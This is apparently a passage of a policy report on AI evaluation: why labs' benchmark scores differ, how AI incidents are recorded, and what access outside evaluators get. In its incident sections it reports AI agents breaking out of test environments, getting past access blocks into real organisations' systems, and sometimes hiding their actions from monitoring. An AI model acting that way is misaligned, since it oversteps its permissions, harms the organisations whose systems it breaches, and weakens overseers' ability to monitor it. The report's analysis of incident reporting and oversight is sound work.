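Different evaluators often get different results for the same model. When government institutes have tested the same model on the same tasks, their results have differed by as much as 23 percentage points. The causes they have identified are mostly mundane, such as a program that misread the model's answers, a limit on reply length or a different prompt. Outside these exercises, results can rarely be compared, because each published score almost always comes from a single organisation.

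### Three institutes and a maths test

The Network ran its first joint test in October and November 2024, just before its founding meeting in San Francisco. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model with downloadable weights, and their technical staff met every week. They chose public benchmarks that were probably already saturated, because they wanted to practise testing together more than to learn about the model.

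The AI safety institutes of Singapore, Britain and the United States tested the same model on benchmarks including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two of them used the same eight examples. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives Singapore's first result as 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The institutes then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different rules to extract its final answers. After debugging, Singapore's result rose to 96.2%.

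The American and British error bars were only about half a point in either direction. Error bars like these measure only random variation, so they would not have revealed a six-point mistake in Singapore's first figure.

Sharing code was a sensible way to find the problem, but it makes the final agreement weaker evidence that evaluators get the same result independently. Singapore's staff had seen the other results when they corrected their own, which key comparison rules are designed to prevent.

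The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. Britain gave basic instructions and got 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The United States asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time improving its instructions, and got 82.7. None of these differences came from a mistake. The institutes concluded that a range of scores across different prompts describes a model better than a single score. They also suggested that evaluators register their methods before a test.

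### Human graders, AI judges and broken tasks

The second exercise, in February 2025, covered Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two more models with downloadable weights, in ten languages. Singapore ran all the tests, and Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese ones on other systems. The exercise therefore compared graders more than laboratories. Institute staff and another language model both graded the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) notes that the human graders sometimes changed their minds when they looked at the same prompt again.

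The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, and every member except the United States took part. One half dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI judges disagreed with the human graders on between 15% and 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. For example, some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask the user a question. The humans failed them for starting, but some AI judges passed them because they hadn't finished. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, so two evaluators who used different graders could report quite different safety scores for the same behaviour.

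For the other half, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two models capture-the-flag tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks. They began with the same settings, including ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect on the success rate, and doubling the token limit barely increased it.

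Temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, mattered for only one of the models. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on the easier benchmark fell by 39%, while Model F was largely unaffected. (The summary of key findings swaps the two models.)

The result on token limits seems to conflict with AISI's tests on The Last Ones, where a much stronger model was still improving at 100 million tokens. The models in the 2025 exercise stopped making progress before they ran out of tokens. Model E reached its limit in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark, but it had often been repeating the same actions. No single token limit suits every model, so organisers of a comparison would have to test each model before choosing its limit.

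Seah and colleagues also found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. If three laboratories had run that task, they might well have agreed with one another and all underestimated the model, because comparing laboratories' results doesn't reveal a fault they share.

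### The same office tasks on two systems

The closest thing so far to a key comparison is a test by the Singaporean and South Korean institutes, published in June 2026. Three models acted as office assistants in 12 tasks. In one, the assistant had to arrange a meeting with another company without revealing that its own employer was thinking of suing. The institutes used the same models, tasks, pass criteria and AI judge, but each built its own software to run the test. Each institute ran every task ten times with each model.

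Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, report how often a model did the whole job correctly and also handled private information safely throughout:

| Who wrote the tasks | Model | Singapore's result | South Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
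| South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs agree to within five points, which is rather good for two separately built systems. The sixth differs by 23 points. With 60 runs on each side, chance could easily produce a gap of about 9 points, but six comparisons would include a gap as large as 23 points only about one time in twenty. The difference is therefore probably real, though the comparison would be worth repeating. It also affected the ranking on Singapore's tasks, where Model B was fully correct most often of the three models in Singapore's runs and least often in South Korea's.

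Similar totals can also hide differences. Model C's overall results on the South Korean tasks are almost the same, but Singapore found its work fully correct in 65% of runs and South Korea in only 50%. More than half of that gap comes from a rule about unfinished runs. Singapore's software stopped 8 of the 60 runs when they reached a limit, and the institute left them out of the calculation:

unfinished runs left out: 34/52 = 65%

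unfinished runs counted as failures: 34/60 = 57%

An evaluator could defend either rule, but a reader who doesn't know which one applies could wrongly attribute the difference in results to the model.

### What 102,000 published results show

The joint tests covered only a few models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score.

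They also found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, usually the temperature or the maximum length of a reply. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. These figures cover only what reached the database, so a setting would count as missing if the developer published it in an appendix that nobody collected.

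The database has 181 groups of results in which several organisations scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same metric. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, or five points on a test marked out of 100. For example, three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. The benchmark has 500 questions, so chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

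The figure of 51.9% is less reliable than the other two. The five-point threshold does not account for chance variation, which matters for short tests. The software that matched different names for the same benchmark was right only 77.4% of the time in a sample, so some of the disagreements may come from comparing different tests. Others may come from comparing different models. Reuel and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to one organisation and 61.8% according to another. But Llama 3.2 is a family of models with between 1 billion and 90 billion parameters, and the two organisations may have tested different ones.

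Among all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter, a much lower share, 7.2%, shows a gap above the threshold, probably because most of these pairs have no two scores on the same metric to compare. The 181 groups are thus a small and unusual sample, and nobody knows how often a second evaluator would disagree with the other 98.2% of results.

### A data format that nobody has to use

Evaluation Cards draws its scores from Every Eval Ever, a data format and a public collection of results in that format. A record lists the model tested, the tester, whether the tester was the developer or an outsider, and the software and version used. It also includes the source of the questions, the scoring rule, the lowest and highest possible scores, the settings and the result. Evaluators can add the outcome of each question as well as the total.

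The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities, companies and non-profit organisations, runs both projects. It can't require anyone to use them, so it tries to make them easy to use. Earlier schemes asked evaluators to fill in new forms, and few did. The coalition's converters translate the logs that three popular testing programs, including AISI's Inspect, already produce. Evaluation Cards then shows readers which fields are blank, without giving grades or setting a pass mark.

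Volunteers maintain Evaluation Cards, and anyone may propose a change. Adding a field or redefining an existing one requires a written proposal and 21 days of public comment. The proposal passes unless a steering group member blocks it, and that member must explain why in writing and suggest a way forward. If a change would break older records, the old and new versions both remain in use for at least 90 days. IUPAC's much longer comment period would be hard to copy in AI.

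CODATA also relies on people finding its work useful, but national laboratories support it. If Evaluation Cards has fewer than two active maintainers, it will get only security fixes and corrections until more people volunteer. A developer that leaves its settings blank loses little, whereas a national laboratory that fails a comparison can have its entry suspended.

### Three evaluators and 400 questions

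Suppose that three evaluators run one model on the same 400 questions and report scores of 62%, 66% and 74%. They would first want to know whether chance could explain the differences. If p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions, then:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The middle result has a standard error of √(0.66 × 0.34 / 400) = 0.024, or 2.4 points. The other two have standard errors of 2.4 and 2.2 points. The highest and lowest scores differ by 12 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(2.4² + 2.2²), or 3.3 points. A gap this large would occur by chance about once in 4,000 times.

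Even this calculation overstates how much the scores could differ by chance. It treats the 400 questions as a random sample from a larger pool, but all three evaluators used the same questions, so chance differences can come only from variation between runs. Suppose the model always gets the same result on 320 of the questions and has an even chance of answering each of the other 80 correctly. The standard error of each score is then √(80 × 0.25) = 4.5 questions, or 1.1 points, and the standard error of the difference between two evaluators is 1.6 points. On that assumption, even the four-point gap between 62% and 66% probably has a cause other than chance.

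Most of the 12 points must therefore come from the protocol, meaning everything the evaluators did to run and score the test, unless they didn't really test the same model. They should compare:

- the exact model version, the company whose servers ran it and any compression
- the version of the question set, and any questions that someone dropped
- the wording of the prompt, including any worked examples
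- the temperature and other settings that control randomness
- the limits on tokens, steps and time, and the rule for unfinished runs
- the scaffold and tools
- the program that extracts answers, the judge and its instructions
- the number of attempts and the way they were combined

The evaluators can find the cause without rerunning everything. Each can first grade the others' saved answers with its own program, which takes little compute. If the gap closes, the grading caused it. If it doesn't, they can compare the results question by question. The run that scored 74% has 48 more correct answers than the one that scored 62%. There might be 60 questions answered correctly only in the first run and 12 only in the second. Reading those 72 pairs of transcripts should show whether, say, a token limit cut off the answers. The evaluators can then rerun the test, changing one setting at a time.

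### Designing a key comparison for AI

A key comparison needs something that stays the same from one laboratory to the next. A model with downloadable weights does this better than a metal weight, because every laboratory can have an identical copy and confirm it with a checksum. The laboratories can also test at the same time instead of sending one object across borders, so the work could take weeks instead of eighteen months. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer would have to keep one version available and unchanged. The pilot laboratory, which organises the comparison, could run the same short test at the beginning and end to check for changes.

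The comparison should probably have two rounds. In the first, everyone would follow the same written protocol, including the rule for unfinished runs. If the results differed by more than expected by chance, someone would have made a mistake or the protocol would be unclear. In the second, each laboratory would try to get the best performance from the model within a fixed budget. The spread in scores would show how much they depend on the evaluator's skill. The 2024 exercise did a little of each, since the institutes used much the same method on the maths problems and deliberately different prompts for reading comprehension.

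Each laboratory would send the pilot its score, uncertainty and full logs before seeing anyone else's, and the pilot would query odd scores without giving hints, as in metrology. Under these rules, Singapore might have found its problem unaided. If it hadn't, the 89.9% would have stayed in the final report with an explanation beside it. That would have embarrassed Singapore, but it would have helped anyone who wanted to know how often competent laboratories make such mistakes.

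The logs would need a common format so that the pilot could compare them question by question. The Every Eval Ever format already covers much of what the pilot would need. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record each change they make to a protocol during an evaluation, why they made it and how it affected the results. In the second round, these records would show how the best laboratory got its score.

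Finally, the organisers would publish a reference result from the first round, with its uncertainty. A new testing firm could then download the same model, run the same questions and see whether it got the same score. The organisers could release most of the material without spoiling the test, because a frozen model can't learn from the questions. They would need to keep the model off the internet during the test, and hold back the results for some questions so that a firm couldn't copy the reference. Passing would show that a firm could follow a protocol, but the firm might still be poor at getting the best performance from a newer model.

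### What a CODATA-style review could do

A committee could also combine the results from several laboratories, as CODATA does for physical constants. This would be a poor way to treat the three scores of 62%, 66% and 74%, because the evaluators may have tested the model under different conditions. Least squares would give a combined score of 68%, and perhaps none of those conditions would produce that score. The committee would also widen the uncertainty to about 4 percentage points, because the scores scatter 2.7 times as much as expected from their standard errors.

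The committee would do better to estimate how much each setting changes the score. In the cybersecurity exercise, the institutes used AISI's statistical software, HiBayES, to separate the effects of the benchmark, model, temperature, token limit, tools and prompt. The committee could do the same with results from many laboratories, then estimate what an old result would have been under standard conditions. It could also publish its reasons for leaving any result out.

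For now, the committee would have very little data, because few published results have both a second evaluator and a full set of settings. The effect of a setting can also depend on the model, as it did with temperature for Models E and F. A correction that works for one model may therefore be wrong for its successor, so the committee would need new comparisons every few months.

The most important safety tests would be the hardest to include. The organisers of a test on biological weapons could not publish its tasks or logs, so outsiders would have to trust the few laboratories with clearance to see them. Tests of agents also need simulated networks and offices, which laboratories build differently. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes got their 23-point gap even though they had agreed on the tasks, the criteria and the judge. For an unreleased model, the developer would have to give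 several outside laboratories access to the same version at the same time.

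## Can AI incidents be recorded and counted in a common way?

AI incidents are events in which an AI system caused harm or, under some definitions, nearly did. Researchers need records of these incidents to learn how often AI systems do harm once people use them, which tests on a simulated network cannot show. Evaluators also need the records to check test scores against what happens in real use.

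Several organisations already keep records of AI incidents. They disagree so much about what to include that one of the two main public collections is about ten times as large as the other.

### What a count requires

Aviation is the usual model for recording AI incidents. Air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. To calculate a figure like that, people had to agree on what counts as an accident, enter each accident once and record the same facts about each. They also needed airlines to report their accidents, either because the law required it or because the airlines benefited, and they needed data on how far passengers had flown.

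There are competing definitions of an AI incident, competing identifiers for incidents, and competing lists of the facts to record about each one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus even on the definition as of July 2025. Few companies have to report incidents, and hardly anyone knows how much AI systems are used, which is the equivalent of passenger miles in transport safety.

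### The existing schemes

The AI Incident Database is the closest of them to a nongovernmental scientific body. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began work on it in 2018. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a small American non-profit, runs it. Anyone may submit a news story, court filing or other public document. Editors add it to an existing incident record or create a new, numbered one.

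The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They record allegations without ruling on their truth.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an almost entirely automatic monitor. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service scans 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident must lead to actual harm of certain kinds, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or damage to property. A hazard is anything that "could plausibly lead" to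 an incident.

That second category is very wide. In early December 2026, the hazards listed in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included a set of interviews in which Elon Musk warned that AI might wipe out humanity. The AI Incident Database excludes forecasts of this kind, which probably explains a good part of the difference in size between the two.

The OECD has also published a form for others to use. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, including the database and the monitor. They kept those that appeared in at least three of the four and added some essential details, which made 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. They planned to test the form by letting the public submit reports to the monitor, but the OECD is still developing that process.

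Two laws require some developers to report incidents. The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers "critical safety incidents". These include loss of control over a model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. They can also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

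| Scheme | Source of reports | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public documents that anyone may submit | Incident numbers up to 1828 in mid-November | Running on a tight budget |
| OECD monitor | News articles, sorted by software | About 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December | Running as a beta version |
| OECD reporting framework | Whoever adopts the form | No collection of its own | Published; public submissions not yet open |
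| EU AI Act | Developers, to the authorities | No public list | In force since August 2025 for developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers and the public, to the state's emergency office | No public list; anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |

### What the companies disclosed in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then searched the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth intrusion.

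In late August, OpenAI reported that agents had also broken into its own systems during internal tests and had sometimes tried to hide what they were doing, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune.

OpenAI had left at least one incident out of those it had shared. Outside researchers documented that its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Fortune (2026) reported further traces of the agents on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and on text-sharing sites, where they had exchanged over 100 messages.

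The Australian case shows that even a government may wait months to learn of an AI incident. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service. According to the AI Incident Database, officials said that the agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, but they knew of no personal information that it had seen. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws largely on the Guardian's reporting, says that OpenAI found the activity in mid-August and emailed a public government inbox on 10 September. The public learned of the breach two weeks later, when the government announced it (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

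Australia waited 84 days, and for roughly the first eight weeks OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach either. The deadlines in both laws start when a developer learns of an incident, so California's, which is normally 15 days, could at best have shortened the last four weeks of the wait. Anthropic also found its intrusions only because it went back and looked. A duty to report has little effect unless companies keep full logs of their agents' actions and check those logs.

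### The same events in two schemes

In the clearest of Anthropic's cases, testers invented a company for Claude Opus 4.7 to attack, but its web address matched that of a real company. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* records that the model extracted credentials from the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In four runs it carried on after recognising that the target was probably real.

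| | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7: was it an incident? | Yes, number 1627 | Apparently yes, since the monitor describes actual unauthorised access |
| How many? | One of three entries for the July disclosure | No entry of its own; two entries each cover all three intrusions |
| Medicare: was it an incident? | Yes, number 1707 | Unclear from the definitions |
| How many? | One | Probably one, or more if late news articles created new entries |
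| How severe were they? | No standard field for severity | Software assigns a level from three news articles |

The two schemes agree most about whether the Opus 4.7 intrusion was an incident. The Medicare breach is harder to classify. Nobody was hurt, no service is known to have stopped, and no personal information is known to have leaked. Under the OECD's definitions, the breach is an incident if unauthorised entry to a server counts as harm to property or as a breach of protected rights, and a hazard otherwise. Recent entries in the monitor don't settle the matter. It lists a theft of 125,000 documents from Canadian government networks as an incident, and attacks on Greek ministries that defenders stopped as a hazard. The Medicare agent got in, as the attackers in the Canadian case did, but it did about as much known damage as the attacks on the Greek ministries.

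Neither event appears to count as a critical safety incident under California law, because neither caused death or injury. The attempt by OpenAI's agents to hide their behaviour comes closer, if the deception was aimed at the company's own monitoring. Whether it counts would also depend on whether the tests were designed to provoke the deception and whether it made a catastrophe materially more likely, and OpenAI would be the first to decide both questions.

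The counts differ because editors at the AI Incident Database gave each of Anthropic's three victims a separate entry, while the OECD's software groups news articles. Most articles covered all three intrusions, so the software created one entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (OECD, 2026). The software stops adding articles to an event after four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, as happened on 1 September with *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026).

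Human editors aren't fully consistent either. The database has a single entry for unsanctioned actions that both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents took during tests by Britain's AISI. Its guide also allows one entry for a campaign and another for an event within it. That is sensible for someone looking up a case, but adding up the entries can count the same harm twice.

Incident dates are also recorded inconsistently. The Medicare entry uses the date of the breach. The AI Incident Database (2026) dates the Opus 4.7 intrusion 30 July, the day Anthropic announced it, although the OECD's second entry places the three intrusions between April and July. A chart of incidents by month would mix dates of occurrence with dates of announcement.

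Severity is the weakest part of both records. The AI Incident Database counts a scam that used a fake picture of a missing puppy as one incident, and it counts a deadly strike on an Iranian school, in which an AI targeting system was reportedly implicated, the same way. The OECD's software does assign a severity, but it does so when it first adds the event. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies later said their incidents had gone further than they first reported. A severity rating made in the first few days would reflect the milder account.

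### Counting incidents against use

Even a perfect list would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because people use it more every year. Anthropic gave a rare example of the missing figure. It found its three incidents in more than 141,000 test runs, Fortune (2026) reported. The rate depends on what one counts:

incidents: 3 / 141,000 = about 2 per 100,000 runs

runs with an intrusion: at least 6 / 141,000 = about 4 per 100,000 runs

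The second figure is higher because the Opus 4.7 incident alone involved four runs. Both figures could mislead, because if most of the runs had no internet access, the rate among those that did would be much higher. Neither figure measures how often incidents happen with ordinary customers, who rarely ask a model to attack a company. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would require OpenAI's number of runs, counted in the same way and searched as thoroughly.

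Without such figures, the lists mostly measure what someone noticed and wrote down. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had seen reports of fake election videos there and then worked back through the local press. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

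Differences in how much developers disclose also distort the record. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Anthropic's models may behave worse than other developers' models, or Anthropic may publish more. A customer who relied on the count would avoid the company that disclosed the most.

### The list of software flaws

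Computer security has had a shared list of flaws for much longer. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database (2024)* says that the AI Incident Database was partly inspired by this list, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). In the 1990s, each maker of security software used its own names for flaws, so a customer with two scanners could not easily tell whether both had found the same one. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, launched CVE in 1999 with 321 entries.

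A CVE entry deliberately contains only a number, a short description and some references. Every scanner and government warning uses the number CVE-2021-44228 for the flaw in the logging tool Log4j that alarmed companies around the world in 2021. An international association of security teams maintains a separate system for scoring how severe a flaw is. Two flaws generally get separate CVE numbers if a programmer could fix one without fixing the other.

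No general law makes software companies use the list, but hundreds of organisations, including Microsoft and Google, now assign numbers themselves under its rules. This benefits them because customers need to know which update fixes which flaw. Outsiders can also find flaws in products they have bought, so if a company stays silent, a researcher may publish first.

The programme's weak point was its funding, which came from the US Department of Homeland Security through a contract with MITRE. In a letter made public on 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the programme's board that the contract would expire the next day and that national databases, security tools and emergency response could suffer. Within hours, the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended the contract for eleven months. CISA later attributed the scare to contract administration and said that funding had never been the problem.

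Users had seen, though, how much the programme depended on a single government contract. On 16 April, some board members announced a CVE Foundation to move the programme to an independent non-profit. In May, the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database, and a group in Luxembourg started a decentralised numbering system. These are useful backups, but if they became rival lists, security staff would have the same problem as in 1998, when there was no common one. In September, CISA argued for keeping the programme in public hands. The foundation had not replaced the government, even after the government nearly let the contract lapse.

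CVE is a good precedent for assigning identifiers but a poorer one for recording incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's account, the Medicare agent found a way to run instructions on the server through its public interface. If other organisations use the same software, that flaw could have a CVE number, and their staff would know what to repair. The entry would not cover why an agent with a research task broke in or whether it might do so again elsewhere, and there may be no single update that fixes that behaviour.

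### What a scientific body could add

A scientific body could define the terms. How the Medicare breach is classified depends on whether unauthorised access is itself a harm, and a committee could decide that and give worked examples. It could do the same for near misses. The AI Incident Database usually leaves out cases in which a system's own safeguard stopped the danger, whereas the OECD's definition of a hazard is broad enough to include them. OpenAI seems to want this kind of agreement. After the wiki story came out, it wrote that "it's past time for us to define standards" for sharing these events.

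The body could also issue numbers that every scheme would cite, as CVE does. It should number the disclosure, the episode and each affected organisation separately, so that users could count any of the three. Anthropic's July announcement would then appear in any database as one disclosure with three affected organisations. A common format should also have separate fields for when an event happened, when the developer found it, when the victim learned of it and when the public did. For the Medicare breach, those dates run from June to late September, and much of the public complaint was about the gaps between them.

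Editors could then test the rules by independently classifying the same reports, much as laboratories measure the same item in a key comparison. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind, in which two experts and eight language models classified reports from the AI Incident Database. Some groundwork for formal standards also exists. McGregor's *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) credits the OECD's framework with prompting work on incident reporting at ISO and at ETSI, a European standards organisation.

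None of this would make companies release reports they prefer to keep private. McGregor argues that the main obstacle is liability. Engineers need a frank account of how a product hurt someone in order to fix it, but the injured person's lawyer will ask for the same account in court. McGregor therefore advises governments to start with security incidents, where companies are used to sharing information. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the terms and open a path to federal reporting.

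Companies have some reason to cooperate. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, McGregor points out that without good statistics the public will blame careful companies for the harm that careless ones do. A scientific body could offer to receive reports in confidence. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* already includes cases that companies shared anonymously, but only two. Outsiders discovered the wiki edits because the wiki was public, and they have no similar way to find an intrusion that appears only in a developer's logs. A scientific body can neither order a company to search those logs nor promise that a court will never see what the company finds, because only a legislature has those powers.

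## Why would AI developers submit to the standards, and who would pay?

AI developers have much less reason to accept outside measurement than national laboratories had. Exporters needed certificates that foreign regulators would accept, so a laboratory that stayed out of the metrology arrangement would have lost business. Hardly any customers ask AI developers for a certificate, and a company can sell a model that no outsider has tested. Because the company owns the model, it also normally decides who may test it, for how long, and what they may publish.

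Even so, developers gave outsiders much more access in 2026 than before, mostly under public pressure after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Laws have only begun to require such access.

### What evaluators can see

Outside evaluators usually get "black-box" access, which means they can send prompts to a model and read its answers but can't look inside it. They also tend to get days instead of weeks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose three access levels:

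| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as the probability of each word | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: all the internals, and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

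The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to the three standards in the code: best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" processes.

Deeper access can make a test far cheaper. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in every 1,000 tries. An evaluator who can only read answers needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it even once:

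1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.95

With grey-box access, the evaluator could read the probability of that word directly after a single try.

Developers have reason to be careful with evaluators, who could leak trade secrets or unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. Evaluators are also targets for hackers. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key to public AI models from METR in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Other industries handle such risks with temporary accounts, activity logs and reading rooms on the company's premises. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns not stop safety-critical tests and that everyone use the same names for levels of access.

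White-box access to a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the break-in at Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on the company, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place it uses a model. Apollo therefore wants "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with about the same access as its employees.

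### The AI Evaluator Forum's terms

The nearest thing to a nongovernmental standard on access is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that tests AI models, founded and chairs the forum, a group of twelve research organisations. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a third-party evaluation. The evaluator must have enough technical access to assess what it is testing, be free of the developer's control, and disclose possible conflicts of interest. A checklist shows readers which conditions an evaluation met.

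In September 2026 the forum followed this with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), whose more than 100 initial signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter lists METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. All three employ people who helped write AEF-1, judging by the author list in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Their adoption shows that evaluators will follow their own rules, but getting developers to accept those rules is harder.

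Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the forum's members are too close to the industry and to one another. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. (He also signed the forum's letter as co-founder of a company that insures AI.) A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, goes through AEF-1 clause by clause. On the AEF-1 checklist, organizations report whether their evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or its direct competitors. The journal PNAS, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. When METR assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026, one of its evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job, but METR could still correctly answer "no" to the checklist question.

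That example comes from METR's own disclosures, so METR didn't hide the talks. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose conflicts, which covers some of what the checklist misses. The forum could close most of these gaps with a few more questions. Bak-Coleman also raises the problem that evaluators want to be invited back, which gives them an incentive to be gentle. That problem would be much harder to deal with, because disclosing the incentive doesn't remove it.

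### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on other developers to do the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge in response. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

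Anthropic began in October by bringing six METR employees into its offices and giving them company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models.

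Outsiders can seldom judge such arrangements, because the contracts are usually private. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to twelve evaluation projects but had to infer their independence from public documents. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses an unusual amount about the pilot's terms, so readers can compare them with the forum's five conditions.

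| Condition in the forum's letter | Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | Transluce controls its report and takes no payment. OpenAI pays for computing and approves the staff. |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | OpenAI chose four organisations. |
| Publication, with narrow and time-limited redactions | OpenAI may request redactions of any non-public information. Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models. |
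| Protection from retaliation | The published terms mention none, but Transluce can take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. |
| Access like that of senior staff | Transluce gets a handful of models and selected documents, and OpenAI decides on requests for more. |

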